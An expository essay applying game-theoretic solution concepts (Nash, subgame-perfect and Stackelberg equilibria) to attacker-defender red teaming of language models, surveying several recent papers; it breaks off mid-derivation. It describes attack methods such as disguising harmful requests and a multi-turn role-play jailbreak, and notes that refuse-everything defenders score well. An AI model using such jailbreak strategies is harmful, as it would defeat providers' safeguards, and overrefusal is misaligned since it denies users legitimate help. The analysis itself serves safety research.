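# Choosing a solution concept for sequential attacker-defender games in adversarial testing

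## What does a researcher choose when choosing a solution concept?

Adversarial testing, which AI developers usually call red teaming, means looking for a system's failures by trying to cause them. For a language model, this involves writing prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, counting how often they succeed, and often retraining the model on the successful ones. Because human testers are expensive, researchers now also train a second language model to write the attacks. In some projects, the attacking and defending models train against each other, each adapting as the other improves.

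Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can describe good play for both sides. A game in this technical sense specifies what the players can do and what they want, but not what they will do (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994, *A course in game theory*). Determining that requires a solution concept, a rule for deciding which combinations of behaviour count as the outcome of the game. Researchers working on the same problem choose different solution concepts. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, analyse red teaming with Nash equilibrium, while Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue for subgame-perfect equilibrium in nearly the same exchange.

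### One round of red teaming as a game

In the system of Liu and colleagues, each round starts with a seed, a short request from a dataset. Some seeds are harmful (write a program that deletes government files) and some are harmless lookalikes (write a program that reads public government files). The attacker rewrites the seed, either making a harmful request stealthier without changing its intent or making a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender answers the rewritten prompt. A judge (a classifier or reward model) then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

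Without the benign seeds, every prompt would be harmful, so a defender could win every round by refusing everything, and training would produce a useless model.

To model adversarial testing as a game, a researcher has to specify the players, their actions, what each player knows when it acts, and the payoffs. The players are the attacker and the defender, whether a single language model plays both roles under different instructions, as in Liu and colleagues' system, or two models are trained separately, as in Wen and colleagues' work. The actions are the prompts the attacker could write and the answers the defender could give. The attacker writes its prompt before any answer exists, and the defender sees the finished prompt but neither the seed nor the attacker's private reasoning.

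Finally, the judge supplies the payoffs. In Liu and colleagues' training setup, the defender gains a fixed amount for a safe answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains or loses a second amount depending on whether it refused when it should have. The attacker receives the negative of both amounts. The judge isn't a player, but its mistakes affect the payoffs. If it wrongly labels a harmful answer safe, both players receive the payoffs for a safe answer.

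A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and general-sum if it doesn't have that restriction. Real training setups tend to depart from zero-sum. Liu and colleagues also reward both players for following an output format, and the attacker for staying faithful to the seed, and neither reward is matched by a loss to the other player. They treat these extra terms as limits on allowed behaviour, so that the game within those limits stays zero-sum, but they concede that the training code enforces the limits only through soft penalties. Wen and colleagues give the attacker the negative of the defender's reward plus a format bonus, and their formal model has a separate payoff for each player from the start. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes rewards that are "typically asymmetric", since they depend on whether the attack worked and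 whether the defender finished its original task. Under that scheme both players can do badly in the same round, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

### Policies, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A policy, which game theorists call a "strategy", is a player's full plan. It gives an action or a probability distribution over actions for every situation the player can distinguish. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, suggests thinking of a policy as instructions for an agent who plays on someone's behalf. The instructions must be complete enough for the agent to carry on whatever the other players do. A trained defender is a policy in this sense, because it will produce some answer to any prompt, including prompts that no attacker has ever sent.

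A toy version of the round is small enough to solve by hand. The attacker sends either a disguised harmful request or a benign request in suspicious wording, and the defender answers or refuses. Under the convention behind Liu and colleagues' theoretical result, an unsafe answer earns the defender −1 and a plain refusal earns 0. The toy version adds a score of +1 for a useful answer to a benign request. The game is zero-sum. The defender sees the prompt and, in this version, can tell the two requests apart, so it has four policies rather than two.

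| Defender's policy | Score if the attacker sends the harmful request | Score if the attacker sends the benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse the harmful, answer the benign | 0 | +1 |
| Answer the harmful, refuse the benign | −1 | 0 |
| Answer both | −1 | +1 |

A best response is a policy that gets a player the highest possible score against a given policy of the other player. There can be more than one. If the attacker always sends the harmful request, "refuse both" and "refuse the harmful, answer the benign" are both best responses for the defender, since each scores 0 and the other two policies score −1.

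A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. Suppose the attacker sends the harmful request, and the defender would refuse that request but answer the benign one. This pair is an equilibrium because the defender can't score above 0 against that attacker, and the attacker would only give the defender a point by switching to the benign request. The pair in which the attacker sends the harmful request and the defender refuses both is also an equilibrium. The benign request is then an unused prompt, one that the attacker never sends in equilibrium, so the defender loses no points by having a bad reply to it.

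Some games have an equilibrium only if the players can randomise. In a variant of the toy game, the attacker sends the same words either way and chooses only the purpose behind them, which the defender can't see. The judge, who knows the purpose, gives the defender +1 for the right reply (refusing a harmful purpose, answering a benign one) and −1 for the wrong one. The attacker picks the benign purpose if the defender always refuses and the harmful one if the defender always answers, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Textbooks call this game matching pennies, and *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) shows that in its only equilibrium each player chooses each action with probability one half. A policy that randomises in this way is called a mixed policy. Language models normally sample their output, so mixed policies are ordinary for them.

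A defender that refuses half the time averages 0 whatever the attacker does. If it refuses 70% of the time, an attacker that has noticed always picks the benign purpose, and the defender averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The defender's exploitability is the value of the game minus its average payoff against a best-responding attacker, which here is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4.

### The game tree and backward induction

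The table omits the order of moves because it treats the two policies as choices made once, before play begins. A game tree restores that order. In the tree for the toy game, the attacker moves first, with one branch for each request. Each branch leads to a point where the defender moves, with one branch for answering and one for refusing. Each of the four end points has a payoff.

Information sets represent what the defender knows. An information set is a group of points in the game tree that the player moving there cannot tell apart. In the toy game, the defender reads the prompt and knows which branch it is on, so each of its two points is its own information set. In the hidden-purpose version, both points belong to one information set, so the defender must use the same policy at both.

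A subgame is a part of the tree that could be a game on its own. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives three conditions: it begins at an information set with a single point, it includes everything that follows, and it never splits an information set. The toy game therefore has three subgames, namely the whole game and the defender's decision after each request. The hidden-purpose version has only one, the whole game, because any smaller part would split an information set by separating points the defender can't tell apart.

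Backward induction solves a tree from its end. After the harmful request, the defender refuses, because refusing scores 0 and answering scores −1. After the benign request, it answers, because answering scores +1 and refusing scores 0. The attacker can predict both responses and wants the defender's score to be low, so it sends the harmful request, which leaves the defender with 0 instead of +1. The procedure therefore finds the equilibrium with the discriminating defender but not the one with the defender that refuses both requests.

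Backward induction has limits, which Osborne sets out. If a player is indifferent between two replies, the method doesn't determine which one they will choose, and the previous player's best move may depend on that choice. The method also has no starting point in a game with no last move, which is a problem for a conversation that can always run to another turn. It fails immediately in the hidden-purpose version, because the defender's best reply depends on how likely each purpose is, and that depends on the attacker's policy. Subgame-perfect equilibrium extends the idea beyond the cases where backward induction gives a clear answer. It is a Nash equilibrium that remains one in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

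### The minimax theorem

For zero-sum games there is a strong result that takes much of the heat out of the choice between concepts. John von Neumann proved it in 1928. Let the defender's payoffs fill a matrix $A$, with one row for each of its policies and one column for each of the attacker's, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two sides mix over rows and columns. Then

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^{\top} A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^{\top} A q .$$

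The left side is the highest score the defender can guarantee if the attacker learns $p$ and responds as harmfully as possible. The right side is the lowest score the attacker can hold the defender to if the defender learns $q$ and responds. By the theorem, the two are equal, and this number is the value of the game, so neither side loses anything by having its mixed policy known in advance.

The minimax theorem requires two players with exactly opposed payoffs, finitely many policies on each side, and freedom to randomise. Without randomisation, its conclusion fails in the hidden-purpose game, where the defender can guarantee itself only −1 with a fixed reply and the attacker can hold the defender only to +1 with a fixed purpose. When both players can randomise, both values are 0.

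If prompts and answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the theorem covers the idealised zero-sum version of red teaming. It doesn't cover the choice of weights for two neural networks, which is what training adjusts. Extensions of the theorem to continuous choices need the payoff to be roughly concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, which shouldn't be expected for a network's weights. Without this condition, the order of moves can change the payoff. For example, suppose one player picks $x$ to maximise $(x-y)^2$ and the other picks $y$ to minimise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $x$ is chosen first, the minimising player picks the same number and the payoff is 0. If $y$ is chosen first, the minimising player's best choice is ½, and the payoff is ¼.

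The theorem doesn't apply to general-sum games either, and the outcome there can depend heavily on who fixes a policy first. A Stackelberg equilibrium describes the case where a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it and best-responds.

### Prediction, target and guarantee

Researchers may want a solution concept to predict how opponents will behave, to describe the model that training should produce, or to provide a guarantee about the worst case. Philosophers have long separated some of these questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, for instance, discusses whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes separately from whether the theory predicts what people do. Red-teaming papers often don't distinguish between these uses, even though a concept that works well for one can work badly for another.

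Using Nash equilibrium as a prediction requires some reason to think that players will reach it. Osborne describes two main approaches. In one, the players have long experience of the game against many opponents, and their behaviour has settled down. In the other, they reason from what they know of each other's aims, although this often leaves many outcomes open. Neither approach fits a model in its first week of release especially well. General-sum games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, in which case the concept alone doesn't determine which one to expect.

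The case for equilibrium as a guarantee is much better, provided that the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose that in equilibrium some prompt drew an unsafe answer, worth −1 to the defender. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium policy must already hold the defender's payoff to −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it wasn't best-responding and the pair wasn't an equilibrium. The argument doesn't require real attackers to be clever or well informed. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium defender gets at least its equilibrium payoff against any attacker the model allows, at least as the judge measures it.

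In a general-sum game, an equilibrium policy may not provide that floor. Suppose a company can run one of two filters on each request, one against petty fraud and one against a much graver harm, and the attacker chooses an attack without knowing which filter is on. Each filter blocks its own kind of attack completely. If fraud gets through, the company loses 1 and the attacker gains 3. If the grave harm gets through, the company loses 10, but this attacker, who mostly wants money, gains only 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, the company runs the fraud filter three quarters of the time, the attacker attempts fraud ten times in eleven, and the company loses about 0.91 per request on average. Against an attacker who cares only about causing the grave harm, the same policy loses an average of 7.5 per request. If the company instead ran the fraud filter one time in eleven, it would lose an average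 of about 0.91 per request against either kind of attack.

The equilibrium might describe money-minded attackers quite well and still be a bad basis for a safety claim. The cautious policy comes from assuming that the attacker wants only to hurt the company. That assumption is a poor description of an attacker who wants money, who would respond to the cautious policy by attempting fraud every time.

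A guarantee can also be too weak to serve as a training target. In the toy game, developers would prefer the defender that answers the benign request to the one that refuses both requests, but both defenders have a worst case of 0 and both are part of a Nash equilibrium.

Training may also fail to reach a good target. Liu and colleagues state in their appendix that their theorem describes what holds at an equilibrium and does not guarantee convergence to one. Wen and colleagues say that computing their equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by freezing one player while the other improves, then swapping. In the hidden-purpose game, an extreme version of this procedure, in which each player switches to a fixed best reply at every turn, never settles. The defender refuses, the attacker turns benign, the defender starts answering, the attacker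 turns harmful, and the defender goes back to refusing. Real training takes smaller steps and may behave better. But developers ship the defender they have when the run stops, and Liu and colleagues' theorem puts no bound on how exploitable that defender is.

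## Who moves first, and what does each side see?

After release, a model may keep the same weights for weeks or months, and attackers can send it as many prompts as their budgets allow. The attacker writes first in every exchange, but the model's policy, which covers every prompt it might receive, existed before the attacker wrote anything. So either side can correctly be said to move first. Some of the disagreement about solution concepts comes from researchers using "first" for different events.

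### Three orders of play

The game tree represents the order of messages, which is the sequence of prompts and answers within an exchange. In both red-teaming systems described so far, the attacker sends the first message.

The order of policies, meaning the sequence in which the two sides fix their full plans, matters because trained defenders make mistakes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 prompts out of 10,000. If attackers must reveal their prompts before the developers finish training, the developers can train on exactly those prompts. If the developers finish first, the attackers only need to find one of the five and can then send it every time. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) states that the defender has a significant advantage when the attacker goes first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of attacks on image classifiers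 and similar systems, notes that many papers never state the order. Any paper about "white-box" attacks, where the attacker has full access to the model, implicitly assumes that the defender moves first.

The order of updates is the sequence in which training changes the two sides. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, so each update changes attacker and defender together. Wen and colleagues alternate between updating the attacker and updating the defender. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use two separate models and update both in every iteration, because they consider alternating updates inefficient and potentially unstable. These differences don't affect the order of messages, which is the same in all three systems.

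How often each side updates can determine which side leads, though. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, use the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays unchanged for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the provider retrains it every couple of hours, spammers who change their emails once a week need emails that will do well against the retrained filter, so they have to anticipate the provider's response.

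The side that updates more slowly becomes the leader. Zrnic and colleagues prove that natural learning rules converge to the corresponding Stackelberg equilibrium when one side updates much more often than the other. Their proof relies on conditions such as convex losses, which language models don't satisfy, but the slower side leads whenever the faster side has time to adapt before the slower one changes again.

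### How four published models assign the roles

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) calls the defender the leader, which is unusual in recent red-teaming papers. The table compares its model with the three systems above.

| Model and solution concept | Who leads | What each side observes | Payoffs | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
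| Liu and colleagues (Self-RedTeam): Nash | Attacker writes first | Defender sees the prompt but not the seed; each side's reasoning is private | Zero-sum, with extra rewards for format and faithfulness | At equilibrium, the defender's answers are safe |
| Wen and colleagues (MAGIC): subgame-perfect | Attacker writes first | Defender sees the prompt but not the attacker's reasoning | Opposed, plus a format bonus for the attacker | The exchange is sequential, so the defender should respond optimally to every prompt |
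| Paulus and colleagues (AdvGame): Nash | Attacker writes first | Attacker sees the seed and whether it is harmful; defender sees only the rewritten prompt | General-sum | The two sides' aims aren't exact opposites |
| Han and Zhu: "subgame-perfect Stackelberg" | Defender, in each round | Both see the whole conversation | Zero-sum | The defender should anticipate follow-up prompts |

In Self-RedTeam, as in the paper by Wen and colleagues, the defender reads the prompt before answering. Wen and colleagues nevertheless criticise earlier work, including Self-RedTeam, for often modelling the interaction as a symmetric game without a sequence of moves. The two papers differ in what they require of the defender's answers to prompts the attacker does not use.

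Liu and colleagues write the objective as $\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}$, where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's policies. Taken literally, this means the attacker fixes its policy first and the defender responds, which is the reverse of the order in deployment. The order doesn't change the value of the idealised zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover two neural networks in training.

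The payoff column reflects a more practical dispute. Paulus and colleagues argue that negating the defender's reward makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good way to decline a harmful request. So they swap the defender's goals for the two kinds of seed and reward the attacker for a compliant answer on a harmful seed and a deflection on a benign one. Gibberish then earns both sides a low reward, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

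### Han and Zhu's defender-led conversation

Han and Zhu model jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get past a model's safety training, as a conversation with several rounds. The attacker moves first with an opening query. In each round the defender accepts, rejects or redirects, and the attacker sees this reply before writing the next prompt. The attacker gets +1 and the defender −1 if the conversation ends in a jailbreak, and both get 0 if it ends safely or with a blocked prompt.

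They are mainly worried about replies that look safe when judged on a single turn. In their example, the attacker asks the model to pretend to be "ExplodoBot3000", and the model declines and offers a safer tip. The attacker then asks how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. If the model goes along with this, the result is a delayed jailbreak. A defender that had looked ahead might have rejected the role-play outright.

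Their solution concept formalises this looking ahead. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, and let $v_1(h)$ and $v_2(h)$ be the payoffs that the attacker and the defender would get from there if both played optimally. For any reply $r$, the attacker's best next prompt is

$$BR(h,r)=\arg\max_{a}\, v_1(h,r,a),$$

and the defender chooses a reply that does best once the attacker has responded to it:

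$$r^*(h)\in\arg\max_{r}\, v_2\big(h,r,BR(h,r)\big).$$

A pair of policies is a "subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium" if, after every possible history, the defender chooses $r^*(h)$, the attacker responds with its best next prompt, and the rest of the conversation meets the same conditions. Han and Zhu assume that the attacker's best response is always unique.

Since no one can search every possible conversation, they replace this with a local condition on prompts close in meaning to the current one. Here $v_1(h)$ is 1 if the current prompt has produced a jailbreak and 0 if it hasn't, and $\bar v_1(h)$ is the average result over nearby variations, drawn from some sampling distribution. The conversation is in a local ε-equilibrium if

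$$\bar v_1(h)\le v_1(h)+\varepsilon,\qquad v_1(h)\ne 1,\quad \varepsilon\ge 0.$$

The situation is called a disequilibrium if the current prompt succeeds, and "fragile safety" if the prompt fails but many of its neighbours would succeed. The target is a prompt that fails and has few successful neighbours, so that the condition holds with a very small ε.

This is weaker than the usual ε-equilibrium in game theory, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Han and Zhu's condition limits the average gain from deviating instead of the largest. Suppose 3 of 100 nearby rewordings would get through. The average is 0.03, so the condition holds at ε = 0.05, but an attacker who finds one of the three gains a full point. Because every outcome is worth either 0 or 1 to the attacker, the usual definition with any ε below 1 would require all 100 to fail. The local condition in effect measures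 how often random sampling near a prompt finds an attack.

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, keeps a list of prompts that have caused jailbreaks and adds prompts that succeed in its own simulated attacks. It then blocks any new prompt whose embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) has a cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more with that of a prompt on the list. Han and Zhu tested it against an attacker that grows a branching tree of prompts, and against a stronger version that favours branches where jailbreaks have been common.

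With 200 queries to the model DeepSeek-V3, the stronger attacker averaged 79.0 jailbreaks per run without the defence and 39.4 with it, over five runs. The weaker attacker's average fell from 54.4 to 13.3. The benefit varied a lot between models. With 100 queries, the stronger attacker's average fell from 31.0 to 18.0 on Qwen-Plus, but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B.

These are real reductions, but the attacker still gets 39 jailbreaks in 200 queries, so it has plenty to gain by trying another prompt. Han and Zhu's evidence for a local equilibrium is a two-dimensional plot in which the remaining jailbreaks look isolated instead of clustered. The experiment also departs from the theory. A Stackelberg follower would know the blocking rule and reword its prompts just enough to fall outside the blocked region, but the attacker in these tests searches without taking the rule into account.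 The defender's policy isn't fixed in advance either, since its list grows with each successful attack.

Another problem with the payoffs is that a defender that blocks everything gets 0, its highest possible payoff. Han and Zhu point out that only about ten blocks per run came from simulated threats, and infer that the defence rarely interferes with ordinary use. But the prompts in these runs came from the attack search, so the results can't show how often the Purple Agent would refuse a benign request.

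### Committing to a reply and committing to a policy

Han and Zhu's recursion is ordinary backward induction, which can solve the same tree without mentioning a leader. Who leads depends on how one divides the conversation into rounds, and that choice doesn't change the tree, the payoffs or the solution. Prompts and replies alternate, and Han and Zhu group each reply with the next prompt, so the defender leads every round. Grouping each prompt with its reply instead makes the attacker the leader, apart from a final prompt that gets no reply.

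With payoffs of only 0 and 1, the attacker will often have many equally good prompts, so the uniqueness assumption is unrealistic. But because the payoffs are exactly opposed, these prompts are also equally bad for the defender, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks, and tie-breaking doesn't restore the distinction.

Other researchers' use of the term gives the label some support. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes a Stackelberg equilibrium as the result of a follower observing a leader's choice and responding, and recommends backward induction for finding it. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that a follower could in theory observe the leader's mixed policy, but in practice more often sees only the action the leader took.

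Work on physical security uses the stricter meaning. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes games that planners have used for patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and for the US Coast Guard. In these games, the attacker observes the defender's policy, including any randomisation, and then chooses a target. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) calls Stackelberg equilibrium the natural concept for security because it assumes that attackers observe the committed policy. In the paper's example, a game ranger commits to a patrol plan and poachers then respond to it.

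The difference matters once the defender randomises. Suppose a patrol tosses a coin to decide which of two equally valuable gates to guard. An attacker who knows this but can't see today's choice fails half the time, while one who can see the patrol goes to the other gate and always succeeds. Han and Zhu's attacker sees the actual reply before choosing its next prompt, so the defender gains no protection from choosing that reply at random.

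Letting their defender commit to a whole policy wouldn't change its payoff in their own game. The defender can already guarantee itself 0 by blocking everything, and no announcement can earn it more.

Committing to a policy can help a player in a general-sum game, even when both sides see everything. Suppose an attacker can leave a service alone, in which case both sides get 0, or send it a probing prompt. After a probe, the provider can answer and leak something minor (+1 for the attacker, −1 for the provider), or close the account and lose a paying customer (−1 for the attacker, −2 for the provider). The provider prefers −1 to −2, so it would answer. By backward induction, the attacker therefore probes, and the provider gets −1. If the provider instead installs an automatic rule that closes the account after any probe, and the attacker knows about it, the attacker stays away and the provider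 gets 0.

The rule works because it makes the provider close the account after a probe, which it would rather not do when the time comes. For the same reason, this outcome isn't subgame-perfect in the original tree. It becomes subgame-perfect if the tree begins with an extra move in which the provider installs the rule and gives up its later choice.

### The older split over who leads

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, build their game around an opening move of this kind. A learner chooses the weights $w$ of a spam filter. A "data generator", which stands for all email senders combined, sees the weights and turns a sample of emails $D$ into a new sample $D'$. The senders want their emails delivered, but pay a cost for changing them. If $R(w)$ is the set of changes that are cheapest overall for the senders given the filter, and $C$ is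 the learner's cost, then the learner chooses

$$w^*\in\arg\min_{w}\;\max_{D'\in R(w)}\; C(w,D').$$

The maximum means that the learner assumes the worst whenever the senders have several equally good responses. A "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium breaks such ties the opposite way. Brückner and Scheffer call the result a special case of subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is consistent with the account-closing example, because the learner's only move here is to commit to a policy, so it has no later decision in which to go back on it.

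Brückner and Scheffer give two main reasons for using a Stackelberg game. First, the game is general-sum, because a fraudster wants profit and doesn't gain exactly what the email provider loses, so planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. Second, Nash equilibrium suits a game in which the senders know nothing about the filter, but real spammers can probe it. However, the learner has to know the senders' costs to predict their response. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which treats their game as an example of a wider class of white-box games, doubts that defenders have this information.

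Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four email collections, training on older emails and testing on later ones. Across 80 test periods, their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard classifier (a support vector machine) in 69 and significantly worse in 6. Compared with a filter based on Nash equilibrium, it did better in 16 and worse in 14. So allowing for an adversary helped a great deal, but the assumed order of moves made almost no difference. But the experiment was a weak test of the order of moves, because the people who wrote the emails had never seen these filters.

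Other researchers make the adversary the leader. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) cites Liu and Chawla's 2009 work as an example, and notes that an adversary who leads can't observe the learner's policy and has to anticipate it. In their chapter *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024), Ge and Zhu also describe the attacker as a leader who crafts adversarial examples and the defender as a follower who updates the model in response. Quanyan Zhu also co-wrote, with Han, the paper that makes the defender the leader.

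Brückner and Scheffer object that an adversary who moves first has to disclose how future data will change before the learner trains, which seems unrealistic for an adversary. The learner then only has to fit a model to the changed data. This objection is good if the attacker can wait until the model is public, but less convincing if the attacker has already acted and can't easily change the attack.

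The learner is most clearly the leader when developers release a model's weights, because anyone can download them and test attacks in private, and the developers can't withdraw the copies. A hosted model is a less clear case because attackers can't inspect the weights. They can still query it, and they learn more about its policy the longer it stays the same.

The adversary is the leader when it must commit to an attack before the defender responds. This would fit a phishing campaign whose messages are already in people's inboxes, or a jailbreak template that thousands of people have copied and that a provider can block within hours. It also fits a published set of attack prompts that developers train against before they release a model. A low attack success rate on that set shows that the model handles attacks available during its training, but people who write new attacks after release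 may succeed much more often.

A provider can be in both positions at once. It might leave its model's weights unchanged for months while updating the filter in front of the model every night. Attackers could then study the model's behaviour at leisure, but they would have to guess what tomorrow's filter will block.

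## What does subgame perfection add to Nash equilibrium?

In the account-closing example, backward induction has the attacker probe and the provider answer, because the provider gets a higher payoff from answering than from closing the account. But the game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the provider's policy is to close the account after any probe, and the attacker leaves the service alone. The attacker has no reason to switch, because it would lose 1 by probing. The provider has no reason to switch either, because its policy has no effect when nobody probes. The threat to close the account gets the provider 0 instead of −1, even though the provider wouldn't want to carry it out if the attacker did probe.

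Reinhard Selten devised subgame perfection to rule out equilibria like this one. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (1994), he dates the concept to 1965 and calls it the simplest refinement of Nash equilibrium. A refinement is a stricter concept that keeps only some of the Nash equilibria. In a 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten explained that he had wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe "disequilibrium behavior" in subgames that play never reaches. He originally called the remaining equilibria "perfect", but came to think this premature because his definition left some problems in unreached parts of a game unsolved. He gave the name to a stricter concept and renamed the older one "subgame perfect".

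Slantchev works through a crisis game which shows that promises can be as empty as threats. Country 1 escalates or holds back, and country 2 sees this before choosing between the same two actions. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. Country 2 does best to hold back if country 1 escalates, which loses 1 instead of 5, and to escalate if country 1 holds back, which gains 1 instead of 0.

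Nash equilibrium also allows country 2 to threaten to escalate whatever country 1 does, in which case country 1 holds back. This empty threat changes the outcome, because country 1 loses 1 instead of gaining 1. In another Nash equilibrium, country 2 holds back whatever country 1 does, which includes an empty promise not to exploit restraint. Country 1 escalates anyway, so the promise doesn't affect the outcome.

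In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives the same payoffs, so an empty threat can't win a player anything. But a Nash equilibrium can still include bad replies to moves that the opponent doesn't make. In chess, for example, a Nash equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001, *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*). If that value is a draw and the opponent makes a losing move, which wouldn't happen in equilibrium, a player following such a policy may still only draw, while a player following a subgame-perfect policy wins.

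For a deployed language model, the equivalent of a blunder is a prompt that an optimal attacker would never choose. Most users aren't attacking the model, so it receives such prompts constantly.

### The formal definition

Osborne and Rubinstein define the concept for games of perfect information, in which each player sees every earlier move. Let a history $h$ be the sequence of moves so far, and let $u_i(\pi_i,\pi_j\mid h)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff if play starts from $h$ and the two players follow $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ from there. A pair of policies $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

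$$u_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_j^*\mid h)\;\ge\;u_i(\pi_i,\pi_j^*\mid h)$$

for each player $i$ (with $j$ as the opponent), every history $h$ at which $i$ has to move, and every alternative policy $\pi_i$. Nash equilibrium requires the inequality only from the start of the game. Selten states the same idea for games in which players may randomise and may move at the same time: an equilibrium is subgame perfect if it induces an equilibrium on every subgame.

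Subgame perfection requires a best reply after every history, including those that a player could reach only through its own mistake. Suppose a defender's policy is to refuse the first half of a two-part request for a weapon design. Subgame perfection still requires a best reply to the second half in the case where the defender has wrongly answered the first. Nash equilibrium doesn't constrain the defender's reply in that case, because the defender's own policy rules the case out. If the defender is a language model that sometimes answers requests it should refuse, it matters in practice whether it refuses on the next turn or keeps answering.

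In a game of bounded length, we can check for subgame perfection by testing changes to one move at a time, instead of every alternative policy after every history. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this as follows. Suppose a player could raise its payoff by changing its policy after some history. Among the changes that raise its payoff, take one that alters the fewest moves, and consider the last move it alters. If altering that move didn't help by itself, the player could leave it unaltered and still gain, which contradicts the choice of a change with the fewest alterations. So if any change helps, some change to a single move helps. Osborne and Rubinstein use this result to show that backward induction always produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a finite game of perfect information, so at least one exists.

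Subgame perfection becomes less convincing as a prediction in long games. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a chain store that faces one possible competitor in each of many cities, one city after another. In each city the store earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it enters and the store cooperates, and 0 if it enters and the store fights. The competitor wants to enter only if the store will cooperate. In the last city the store has no reason to fight, so it cooperates, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier city. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store never fights. This equilibrium requires a competitor to expect cooperation in the twenty-first city even after watching the store fight in the first twenty.

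In the chain-store game, a reputation for fighting could benefit the store because a fight hurts both the store and its competitors. In a zero-sum game, no reputation can get the defender more than the value of the game against an attacker who plays well, so this objection matters less for idealised red teaming.

A single red-teaming exchange has few layers. Its subgames are the whole game and the defender's decision after each prompt. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a reply and $r_D(x,y)$ for the defender's reward. The definition then reduces to the one that Wen and colleagues use. The defender's policy must satisfy

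$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r_D(x,y)]\qquad\text{for every prompt } x,$$

and the attacker's policy must be a best response to that defender. Under Nash equilibrium, the defender only has to maximise an average over the prompts that the attacker sends:

$$\pi_D^*\in\arg\max_{\pi_D}\;\sum_x \pi_A^*(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r_D(x,y)].$$

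Because the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, it maximises this sum by giving a best reply to every prompt that has positive probability. An unused prompt has $\pi_A^*(x)=0$ and drops out of the sum. So both concepts require a best reply to every prompt the attacker sends, and they differ only on unused prompts. If the attacker sent every prompt with positive probability, the two concepts wouldn't differ.

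### A game with two prompts

Suppose the attacker can send only two prompts. $p_1$ asks for something that has no safe and helpful answer, so the defender can only refuse or do harm. $p_2$ asks how to clear a blocked drain. A good answer recommends a plunger, and an unsafe one recommends mixing two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when combined. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the defender's payoffs.

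| Defender's reply | Payoff on $p_1$ | Payoff on $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, helpful answer | not available | +1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe answer | −1 | −1 |

In every Nash equilibrium, the attacker always sends $p_1$. If it ever sent $p_2$, the defender's best response would be to answer $p_2$ well every time and earn +1 on it. The attacker would then do better by sending $p_1$, where the defender can't earn more than 0. Since the attacker always sends $p_1$, the defender must always refuse it, and the value of the game is 0.

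The defender never has to answer $p_2$, so its own payoff doesn't depend on its reply there. The only constraint comes from the attacker, who must have nothing to gain by switching to $p_2$. Let $g$ be the share of good answers to $p_2$ and $u$ the share of unsafe ones, with refusals making up the rest. The defender's average payoff on $p_2$ is $g-u$, and the attacker gains by switching if this is below 0. The condition for equilibrium is therefore

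$$g-u\ge 0,\qquad g+u\le 1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u\le\tfrac12 .$$

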